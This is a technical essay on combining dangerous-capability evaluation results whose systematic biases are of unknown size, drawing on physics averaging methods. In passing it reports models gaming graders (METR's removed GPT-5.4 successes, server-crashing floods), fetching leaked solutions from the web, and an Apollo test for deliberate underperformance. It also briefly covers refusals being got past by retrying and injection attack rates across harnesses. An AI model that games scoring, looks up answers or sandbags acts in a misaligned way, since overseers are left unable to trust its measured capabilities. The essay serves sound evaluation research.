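# Combining dangerous-capability estimates from several evaluation suites when each has a systematic bias of unknown size

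## Capability estimates and the biases that averaging leaves in place

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could, alone or by helping someone, bring about a specific serious harm, such as a break-in to a company's network or the creation of a pathogen. Several organisations now run such tests on the same models and get different results. Some of the difference is due to chance, and the rest comes from how each test works. One test gives the model too small a computing budget, so its figure is too low, while another leaves out the defenders that a real network would have, so its figure is too high. Anyone who wants a single estimate has to combine these results knowing what causes the errors but only guessing how large they are, and several results may be wrong for the same reason. Particle physicists have long faced this problem when averaging measurements that depend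 on inexact theoretical calculations, and the main methods for dealing with it come from them.

### What the evaluations measure, and what hangs on them

An ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can do certain tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. In one study the guide describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work. Both results bear on biological risk, but they estimate different things,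 so an average of the two would be meaningless.

Developers test their own models before release. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested a Chinese model for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Independent evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit, and Apollo Research depend on developers for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts these arrangements by access to the model, information about it and time. An evaluator without enough of any of these will probably underestimate what the model can do.

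Developers use the results to make decisions about release and safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Similarly, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at that level, making it the company's first model to reach it, and described stronger protections against harmful cyber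 actions. OpenAI also planned to give a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions first.

"Cannot rule out" refers to the upper end of a range. The upper end depends on how the analyst treated the possible biases, often more than on the central figure.

Most readers currently combine results from different evaluation suites by informal judgment. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such tests, describes existing tests as tied to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported as separate measurements that nobody can combine into a single profile.

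### Suite, harness, grader, elicitation

In this section, a suite is a set of tasks together with the harness, grader and settings that produce one capability estimate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word more narrowly, for the tasks alone. The wider meaning is more useful for pooling because a new harness or grader can change the estimate even when the tasks stay the same.

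The harness is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory, retries and a budget. The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded, and may be a person, a program or another language model. Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe its elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

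AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are a good example. In one suite, the model had to find weaknesses in target systems and retrieve hidden "flags". It succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. Another test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

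Three successes in 10 attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. A hundred attempts would reduce it to below 5 points, but no number of attempts would remove two biases of unknown size. The estimate is biased upward because the network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would trigger security alerts. The token limit biases the estimate downward, because the model was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger one.

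Whether these features count as errors depends on the question. The missing defenders are part of the specification if the question is whether the model can take over a small, undefended network, but they are a bias, possibly a large one, if it is whether the model can take over a typical bank's network.

### The error model

The usual way to write this down is

x_i = θ + b_i + e_i

where x_i is the figure from suite i. The target quantity θ is the one number that the analyst wants from all the pooled suites, for example the share of expert-level cyber tasks that a given model can complete when well elicited. The bias b_i is the difference between what suite i would give with unlimited data and θ. The last term, e_i, is the error from chance in tasks and runs. It averages to zero, and its standard deviation is the statistical error σ_i, which shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks and runs.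 Porter (2008), in *Averaging Results with Theory Uncertainties*, starts from the same model: the mean of each measurement is θ plus a bias.

More data from one suite improves the estimate of the sum θ + b_i but gives no information about how much of that sum is bias. A long-run score of 60 fits a true value of 60 with no bias and a true value of 68 with a bias of −8 equally well. Van Dyk and Lyons (2023) make the same point about repeated measurements in *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination*. The spread of the results gives an estimate of the statistical uncertainty, but a systematic effect can shift every result by the same amount. The spread may therefore not reveal the effect, and the effect need not shrink as data accumulate.

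Published error bars on AI evaluations often cover only the chance term, e_i. In May 2026, AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. It calculated error bars by resampling its tasks and runs a thousand times and recomputing the estimate each time. Every run had the same cap of 2.5 million tokens and the same simple agent software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. The error bars do not include that bias, b_i, so a pooled estimate that relies on them alone will omit it.

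A more recent result shows that a bias can remain even when the chance term is small. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. If chance were the only source of error, 12 successes in 12 independent runs would put the success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given the model a head start. Another hundred runs with the same error would measure the success rate with the head start more precisely, but would not remove the bias.

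### Which biases are the problem

"Bias" covers several situations that call for different responses. In *Systematic Errors*, the physicist Roger Barlow uses the example of a steel ruler to distinguish them. The ruler was calibrated at 15 °C but is used in a warmer laboratory. Steel expands with heat, so the marks have moved apart and every reading is too short.

Suppose first that the experimenter knows both temperatures and the expansion coefficient. Steel lengthens by roughly 12 millionths per degree, so at 25 °C a length of one metre reads about 0.12 mm short, and the experimenter can remove the bias by adding 0.12 mm. Evaluators can sometimes remove a known bias too. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, which would have made it look less capable than it was. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the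 testers got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts.

Barlow calls the result a mistake if the experimenter never thinks about temperature. Consistency checks may expose it, but no formula can allow for an effect that nobody suspects. The equivalent in AI testing is a broken task. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for AI agents, raised the possibility that a task asks for a script without naming a file path while the grader checks only a specific one. A capable agent can then fail even if its script is correct. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

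Pooling has to deal with the remaining case, in which the experimenter knows that the rule expanded but did not record the temperature, and can say only that the laboratory was at 25 °C give or take three degrees. The correction for a length of one metre is still 0.12 mm, but it now has an uncertainty of about 0.04 mm. This uncertainty grows in proportion to the length measured. Every reading from that afternoon shares the same unknown temperature, so the corrections are either all too large or all too small. Barlow uses the term "systematic error" only for this remaining uncertainty about an effect that the experimenter has recognised.

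AISI knows the direction of the bias from its token cap but cannot measure its size on the same tasks, because without the cap the models succeed so often that the calculation of task length breaks down. Sometimes even the direction of a bias is unknown. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates of the time for the others, and those estimates could be too long or too short.

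For a bias of this sort, the analyst has to supply a rough figure for its size, called the bias allowance and written t. An allowance can be a typical size or a maximum, and the two lead to different answers, so anyone who states an allowance has to say which they mean.

### Nine suites

Suppose nine suites all estimate the same θ in percentage points. Each has a statistical error σ of 3 points and a bias allowance t of 8 points, which is the typical size the analyst assumes for its bias. The analyst takes the plain average. Chance errors in different suites are unrelated, so they partly cancel, and the statistical error of the average is 3/√9, or 1 point.

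How much averaging reduces the biases depends on how they are related. If the suites' biases are unrelated and as likely to be positive as negative, they cancel in the same way as the chance errors, and their contribution falls to 8/√9, or about 2.7 points. Combined with the chance error of 1 point, this gives a total error of √(1² + 2.67²), or about 2.8 points. A single suite would have an error of √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 points, so adding the other eight suites cuts the error to a third.

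Suppose instead that all nine suites share a bias of 8 points, perhaps because they all run the model in the same weak harness. Averaging still reduces the statistical error to 1 point, but the bias remains 8 points.

| Suites averaged | Statistical error | Bias part if biases are independent | Bias part if all share one bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8 |

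An analyst who reported only the statistical error of the nine-suite average would give a 95% interval of about ±2 points, centred roughly 8 points from the truth. The interval's coverage, the share of repeated uses in which it contains the true value, would be practically zero. If the decision threshold is 60, the true value is 64 and the shared bias is downward, the average would be about 56, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model is safely below the threshold. The nine figures would differ by about 3 points, as their statistical errors predict, so their spread would not reveal the bias. Real collections of suites usually fall somewhere between the two cases, because the suites share some causes of bias but not others.

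### Three readings of "± t"

Physicists often publish a result as x ± σ ± t, where σ is the statistical uncertainty and t is the theoretical one. Barlow's example of a theoretical uncertainty comes from electron-positron collision experiments, where physicists calculate the collision rate from a formula worked out only to a certain order of approximation. The formula is slightly wrong, but repeating the calculation gives the same answer, so physicists can't measure the error from the spread of repeated results and have to guess its size. Analysts disagree about what that guess means. Some treat t as a random error, the standard deviation of a probability distribution for the bias. Averaging then reduces independent biases, as it reduced the 8 points to 2.7. A more cautious analyst treats t as a bound, so that the bias lies somewhere between −t and +t, and assigns no probabilities to the values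 within that range. Porter treats t as an estimate of the bias itself, roughly the right size, but its sign is unknown. The average of nine equal suites then keeps the full 8 points. Porter accepts that either 2.7 or 8 could be reasonable, depending on what the people who supplied t meant, but holds that no rigorous procedure exists without more information about the nature of the uncertainty.

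## Putting the results on one scale and listing each suite's biases

All three readings of "± t" assume that every figure x_i estimates the same θ and that the analyst has some idea where each suite's bias comes from. Published results often meet neither assumption, and no averaging formula can fix that afterwards. Before pooling the results, the analyst has to define θ and then list each suite's biases relative to it.

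### Writing down the target quantity

A usable definition of θ specifies the tasks, attacker, tools, budget and criterion for success. Two careful testers who differ on any of these can report very different figures for the same model. In ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to build attacks on 41 real weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and earns more flags as its attacks become more powerful. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American test, but the model never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 weaknesses. An analyst would therefore enter 32% for this suite if θ is defined as progress towards an exploit, but zero if it is defined as finished exploits.

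The definition should include the budget because scores keep rising with it. When AISI raised the limit on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI cites this result and advises evaluators to describe such a score as performance under one harness and budget rather than as the most the model can do. The number of attempts also matters. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network takeover, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

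Testers also run models for different purposes. For measuring the most a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. Comparing two models requires the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness for both. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collates benchmarks, similarly recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing what frontier models can do.

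A figure's bias depends on which of these questions θ expresses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks: 45.9% under a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code. If θ is the most the model can do, then, chance aside, the SEAL score is at least 9.5 points too low, and the Claude Code score may also be too low. If θ is the score under SEAL, the SEAL score has no bias from the harness and the Claude Code score is 9.5 points too high. A developer deciding on safeguards usually needs to know what a determined attacker could get the model to do. Fixed-harness results can still be included in that estimate, but with a negative bias.

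The fixed harness is most useful for comparing two models, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out of the difference between their scores. Random variation between runs still affects that difference. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Claude Mythos Preview. The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 19 points, so there are too few runs to rank the two models.

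### Results that do not belong in one average

*FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives each model a profile of four measures for chemical and biological misuse. The first estimates hazardous knowledge from multiple-choice questions, in logits. The next two are rubric scores, which total the points for how well the model resists a persistent questioner and how usable its harmful answers are. The fourth is the proportion of harmful requests that end without a compliant answer. *FUSE* treats the sum of a logit, a rubric score and a proportion as meaningless.

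Rescaling all the entries to run from 0 to 100 would hide the fact that they measure different things. A model may, for example, know a great deal and refuse to share it. Across the twelve models that *FUSE* tested, the correlations between knowledge, resistance and harmfulness were only 0.33 to 0.56, so an average of the three would describe none of them well. The three scores belong side by side in the report to the decision-maker.

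Results reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and its o3 and o1 models both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct choice, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. Averaging o3's two scores gives 51.5%, which does not estimate performance on either version. The analyst also cannot use these results to convert scores from one version to the other, since 59% on the easier version corresponds to both 35% and 44% on the harder one.

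An analyst can decide whether to pool a suite by asking what estimate it would produce, with unlimited data, for a model whose θ was known. If the analyst can answer by adding a correction of roughly known size to θ, the suite can be included with a bias term; if the analyst has no idea, it should be left out.

### Log-odds for scores near 0 or 100

The error model x_i = θ + b_i + e_i adds a bias to the true value, which works badly for percentages near the ends of the scale. A suite cannot overstate a true 97% by 8 points. The usual remedy is to convert each proportion p to log-odds,

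L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

then pool the values of L and convert the result back. A constant bias on this scale multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so its effect in percentage points shrinks near 0 and 100. A bias that turns 50% into 58% multiplies the odds by 1.38. At 95% the same factor gives 96.3%.

Two comparisons in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show why the choice of scale matters. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, a gap of about 12 points. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, a gap of 19 points. But Opus 4.8's odds of solving a task were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both benchmarks. The close match is partly luck, because the PortBench scores have margins of error of 4 points or more, but the wider gap in points is not evidence that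 leaked public tasks raised GLM-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified.

The statistical error also converts to L, where it is approximately σ / (p(1 − p)), with σ and p written as proportions. For example, CAISI's ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2, 21.4% ± 0.9, becomes −1.30 ± 0.05. CAISI publishes its combined capability scores on a stretched version of the same scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so one unit of L is about 174 points.

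A suite with no successes has log-odds of minus infinity, so analysts often add half a success and half a failure to the counts. For Kimi K3's 0 out of 41, this gives ln(0.5/41.5), or −4.4, with a very large error. Fitting a model directly to the counts avoids this adjustment. For success rates between about 20% and 80%, log-odds and percentage points give nearly the same answer, and percentage points are easier to explain.

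Converting scores to log-odds does not correct for one suite having harder tasks than another. CAISI corrects for this with an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The method needs tasks that several models have attempted, and it assumes that one kind of ability accounts for all the results. NIST's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 uses only ExploitBench, while the other models' scores use more tasks from more areas of cyber work, so NIST gives Kimi K3 a wider interval. If Kimi K3 is worse at writing exploits than at other cyber work, its score is also biased downward, and that bias needs a separate allowance.

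### The bias table

With θ fixed, the analyst draws up a table for each suite, with a row for every known source of bias. Each row gives the sign of the bias (negative if it makes the suite's figure too low), its rough size and the evidence. When the evidence puts a bias on one side of zero, the analyst should split it as b = m + r, where m is the best guess at the bias and r is the part that remains uncertain, because writing it as "±" would discard its sign. The analyst then subtracts m from the suite's figure and sets the allowance t to cover only r. For example, if the analyst knows only that a bias lies between −8 and 0 points, m is −4, so the correction is +4 points and the maximum allowance is 4 points. If every value in that range is equally likely, the typical allowance is 8/√12, or about 2.3 points.

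The table below lists the biases in CAISI's ExploitBench score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Here θ is the share of flags that GLM-5.2 could capture for a capable attacker with a good harness and 100 million tokens per weakness. The bias sizes are illustrative judgments and do not come from CAISI.

| Source of bias | Sign | Rough size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | − | 0 to 7 points | CAISI wrote its own version of the benchmark; the joint test with AISI gave 24% |
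| Token budget | − | Unmeasured | AISI's network scores were still rising at 100 million tokens |
| Leaked solutions | + | Unmeasured | The benchmark is public and uses known weaknesses |
| Grader | + or − | Probably small | Scoring depends on 16 defined flags |
| Refusals | − | Near 0 | GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 ExploitBench tasks |
| Faults in running the model | − | Near 0 | CAISI reproduced two of the developer's published scores |

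The upper figure for the harness comes from SWE-bench Pro. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from SEAL to Claude Code multiplied its odds of success by 1.46, and the same factor would raise 21.4% to 28.5%. This is weak evidence because it comes from a different model doing a different kind of work, but it is better than an arbitrary number. The unmeasured rows also need numbers before pooling, because leaving them blank would amount to assuming that those biases are zero.

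Each suite's biases should stay in separate rows for now. Two suites may share a harness but have different graders, and a single total for each suite would hide that.

### Weak elicitation and the size of harness effects

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieves in a given test and what it could achieve with the best available effort. It makes capability estimates too low. Some of its causes are small details of the test setup. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt supplied by GLM-5.2's developer and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark depending on which programming interface the tester uses to reach its model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant parts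 of a long interaction.

Small weaknesses in a test setup can compound. In a simple calculation from *Frontier Lag*, nine weaknesses that each preserve 95% of a model's capability together preserve only 63%. If each preserves 90%, the total falls to 39%. The calculation assumes that the weaknesses act independently, but in practice a strength in one part of the setup can make up for a weakness in another.

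A model may also underperform on purpose. However, in an Apollo Research test that OpenAI summarises, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly when told that high scores might block its deployment.

The harness is usually the largest source of bias that evaluators can vary at will, but estimates of its effect published in 2026 differ sharply. Zhang and colleagues argue that among models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They note that six leading models spanned only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro under SEAL, about half of what Claude Opus 4.5 gained from a change of harness. They also cite gaps between two harnesses on a smaller software benchmark of 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 for OpenAI's o4-mini. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Scores in the best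 and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for the tenth.

Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) found much smaller harness effects in *InfoOrgBench*. They ran nine models in five harnesses on 150 tasks that involved sorting records into folders. The average effect of a harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. Three identical runs of one model-harness combination differed by up to 0.4 points, so most of the harness effects were hard to distinguish from the variation between runs.

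Most of the studies that found large effects lack that comparison with repeated runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is built around it. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified, which they split into the 45 hardest tasks and a pool of 447 others. They then reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed and counted the tasks that flipped between pass and fail. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, and swapping the model flipped 26%. On the larger pool, where four of the models ran, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

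Liu and Han also explain why some published spans are hard to interpret. They cite one study in which scores from six harnesses spanned 23.8 points over the same models, and another in which scores from five harnesses spanned 27.4 points on one model. Almost all such figures come from single runs, and scores from ten repeats of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points. In the second study, one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a complete connection to the benchmark replaced a minimal one, so the span partly reflects how well the researchers had connected each harness to the benchmark.

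Comparing the best and worst of several harnesses exaggerates the difference further. If reruns vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses would still differ by about 4 points on average. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination once, so if its reruns vary about as much as those on SWE-bench Verified, its smaller gaps could be largely noise, though the 39-point gap could not.

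The harness still matters for pooling. The *InfoOrgBench* figure of under one point is an average over nine models, but an analyst pooling estimates for a single model needs the effect on that model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the harnesses differed by 5.3 points. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit the length limit. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Averaging over models cancels such effects, but they remain in every estimate for the model concerned. Liu and Han's experiment also had only 45 hard tasks, so it would detect a true difference of 13 points on them only about half the time.

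A well-connected, current harness probably biases coding and office-work scores by a few points usually, and occasionally by 10 points or more when it fits the model badly. An old, generic or badly connected harness needs a much larger allowance.

### Cyber and biology

The evidence above comes mostly from coding and office tasks, and dangerous-capability suites often require longer chains of action. Some evidence from security suggests that harnesses can matter more. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the files and messages that an agent handled during ordinary work. With GLM-5.2 as the model, the attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time in one harness, 23.8% in a second and 54.7% in a third. The standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 3.2 points, so chance cannot explain the differences. But the experiment measured how easily an attacker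 could hijack the agent, not how much the harness affects the agent's own ability to attack.

The best evidence would come from a developer and a government institute running the same cyber or biology suite on the same model, but public cases are hard to find. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 comes close because it compares CAISI's results with the developer's claims in each area, but the developer had published no cyber results. CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on a science test and a mathematics test, which suggests that it was running the model properly. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget. It gives no figure for the size of this downward bias.

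CAISI, a government institute, scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% ± 0.9 on ExploitBench when it tested alone, and at 24% when it tested jointly with AISI. The 2.6-point difference is about twice what chance would typically produce if both figures have the same error. It may be due to a change in the setup or to luck.

OpenAI and AISI both tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks, but each used its own, so we can't tell from the results how much the choice of tester matters. In biology, o3's two scores on the Virology Capabilities Test come from a developer and a non-governmental test-maker, and the difference in question format is enough to explain the gap between them. For cyber and biology, the analyst therefore has to estimate the harness row of the bias table from other kinds of work, and should widen its range to allow for that.

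### Leaked answers and unreliable graders

A model that has seen a task's solution, or can look it up, will score too high. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from the code repository in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. CAISI also found models searching the internet for walkthroughs of cyber challenges during its tests.

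If a share λ of the tasks has leaked and the model would otherwise solve a proportion p of them, the leak can raise the score by at most λ(1 − p). With a tenth of the tasks leaked and a true rate of 40%, the bias is at most 6 percentage points, and it reaches that level only if the model uses every leaked answer. Leaks can inflate the scores of weak models most, because those models would otherwise fail more of the leaked tasks.

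Grading errors can lower a score, as when a broken test rejects correct work, or raise it, as when a model exploits a loophole. On some cyber tasks meant to test whether models could exploit a particular weakness, CAISI saw them crash the server with a generic flood of traffic instead. CAISI used a language model to search its records for such cases and human reviewers to confirm them. The correction can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting the scoring and METR removed them.

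Language models that grade other models' answers have biases of their own. Three experts checked a sample of the grades in *FUSE*. The automated judge put the answers in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them about 24 points higher on one measure and 18 on another, out of 100. A suite with that judge could support a ranking, while its absolute scores would need a large downward correction. (Two suites with similar judges may err together, which is a matter for the correlations.)

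The direction of a grader's bias can depend on the true success rate. Let η be the probability that the grader counts a real success as a success, and φ the probability that it counts a failure as one. If the true success rate is π, the suite will report

πη + (1 − π)φ.

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives rough error rates for the simple pattern-matching graders in many tools that test whether an attack gets past a model's safeguards. These graders correctly count about 90% of successful attacks as successes (η = 0.9), but they also count about 30% of failed attacks as successes (φ = 0.3). At a true success rate (π) of 5%, such a grader reports 33%, and at a true rate of 90% it reports 84%. The bias is upward when the true rate is below 75% and downward when it is above. An analyst who estimates η and φ from a sample of human-checked attempts can solve for π and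 remove the bias, apart from the uncertainty in η and φ.

### Attempts that nobody could score

Some attempts end without a result that the grader can judge because the connection fails, the provider blocks the answer, or the model partly complies in a way that fits no category. Many tools record these attempts as failures. Noumi and colleagues found this in their evaluation of PyRIT, a widely used tool for testing AI systems by attacking them.

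They express the damage through the likelihood ratio Λ = η/φ, which measures how strongly a recorded success points to a real one. Let u₁ be the probability that an attempt is unscoreable if it really succeeded, and u₀ the probability if it really failed. Recording unscoreable attempts as failures lowers η to η(1 − u₁) and φ to φ(1 − u₀), so the observed ratio is

Λ̃ = Λ × (1 − u₁) / (1 − u₀).

When u₁ is larger than u₀, the observed ratio is below the true one, so the model looks safer than it is. With Λ = 3, u₁ = 0.3 and u₀ = 0.1, for example, the observed ratio falls to 2.3. Noumi and colleagues expect this to be the normal case, because providers are most likely to block an answer when the attack is working. The most serious successes are therefore the most likely to be missing from the results.

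The reported success rate can fall even when u₁ and u₀ are equal. If they differ, with u₁ = 0.2 and u₀ = 0.05, and the grader is perfect and the true success rate is 40%, then 8 of the 40 real successes in every 100 attempts are unscoreable and the suite reports 32%. Dropping all 11 unscoreable attempts from the count raises the figure only to 36% (32 of 89). The safest course is to report both extremes, which are 32% if all the unscoreable attempts count as failures and 43% if they all count as successes. The true rate must lie between them.

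Evaluators differ in how they score refusals and technical faults. Liu and Han excluded trials lost to infrastructure faults. Vals AI, which runs a cyber benchmark, counts a provider's refusals as failures and publishes how many there were. Epoch AI does not normally count connection errors as failures, but it did in an experiment that compared companies hosting the same models. A refusal is a real failure if θ describes what an ordinary user of the public product can achieve, but it is a source of bias if θ describes what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. To avoid that bias, CAISI tested several American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

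### What public reports leave out

Filling in the table requires details that developers often don't publish. Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two analysts scored the report independently, then settled disagreements with the third author and invited the companies to object.

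Of the 23 criteria in the checklist's summary, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the other seven. The missing items included example questions from the tests, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Coverage also varied within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The three reports appeared before the checklist and were among the more detailed of their time, so they show how much was missing from good reports in 2025, but not the state of reporting in late 2026.

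Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering stated whether the researchers had turned reasoning on.

When a report omits a detail that affects the score, the analyst should widen the allowance for bias. Suppose a report gives Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro without naming the harness, and the analyst thinks SEAL and Claude Code are equally likely. If θ is the score under Claude Code, the bias is −9.5 points for SEAL and zero for Claude Code. The analyst would add 4.75 points to the reported score. The corrected score would then be off by 4.75 points whichever harness was used, so the typical and maximum allowances would both be 4.75. If the report had named the harness, the analyst would have added either 9.5 points or nothing, and this part of the allowance would have shrunk to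 the uncertainty in the 9.5-point gap.

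## Finding out which biases the suites share

As worked out earlier, the bias error for nine suites is 2.7 points if their biases are unrelated and 8 points if they all share one bias. The bias correlation ρ determines where a real collection of nine suites falls between these extremes. ρ applies only to the part of each bias that remains uncertain after the analyst's correction.

### Comparing the suites pair by pair

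For each pair of suites, the analyst lists the tasks, grader models, harness code, model access and elicitation methods that the two share. Any shared item can give both suites the same bias.

| In common | Biases likely to go together |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Leaked solutions, broken tasks, tasks easier or harder than θ calls for |
| Grader model | Leniency or strictness, mistakes on the same kinds of answer |
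| Harness code | Missing tools, lost context, a poor fit with the tested model |
| Model access | Refusals, connection faults, a test version that differs from the released model |
| Elicitation methods | Weak prompts, too few attempts, too small a token budget |

The analyst then assigns a separate ρ to each source of bias. *Averages of b-hadron, c-hadron, and τ-lepton properties as of 2023* (2024) describes how the Heavy Flavor Averaging Group does this for measurements of short-lived particles. The group splits each experiment's systematic uncertainty by cause. Where two measurements depend on the same outside input, such as a particle's lifetime, it treats that part of their errors as correlated. It adds any part with no shared cause to the statistical error. Experiments break down their uncertainties in different ways, so the group relies on members from the experiments to make the categories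 match. An analyst working only from published AI evaluations may need to ask the evaluators which harness and grader they used.

A ρ between 0 and 1 is the share of the variance in each suite's bias that comes from a part common to both suites. This assumes that each bias is the sum of the common part and a separate part of its own, and that the two biases have the same typical size. If the common and separate parts are each typically 4 points, ρ is 16/(16 + 16), or 0.5.

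The analyst's corrections can also correlate the suites' errors. In the bias table for ExploitBench, the upper figure for the harness came from a single comparison on SWE-bench Pro. If the analyst corrects five suites with that figure and it is wrong, all five corrected scores will be wrong in the same direction, even if the harnesses share no code.

Chance errors can be correlated too. Different groups of physicists who calculate the properties of particles by simulation sometimes analyse the same simulated data, as *Review of lattice results concerning low energy particle physics* (2013) points out. *The Nucleon Axial Form Factor from Averaging Lattice QCD Results* (2026) therefore assumes that only the statistical errors in such results are correlated. Similarly, if several suites use the same tasks and those tasks happen to suit the model, its scores will be too high on all of them.

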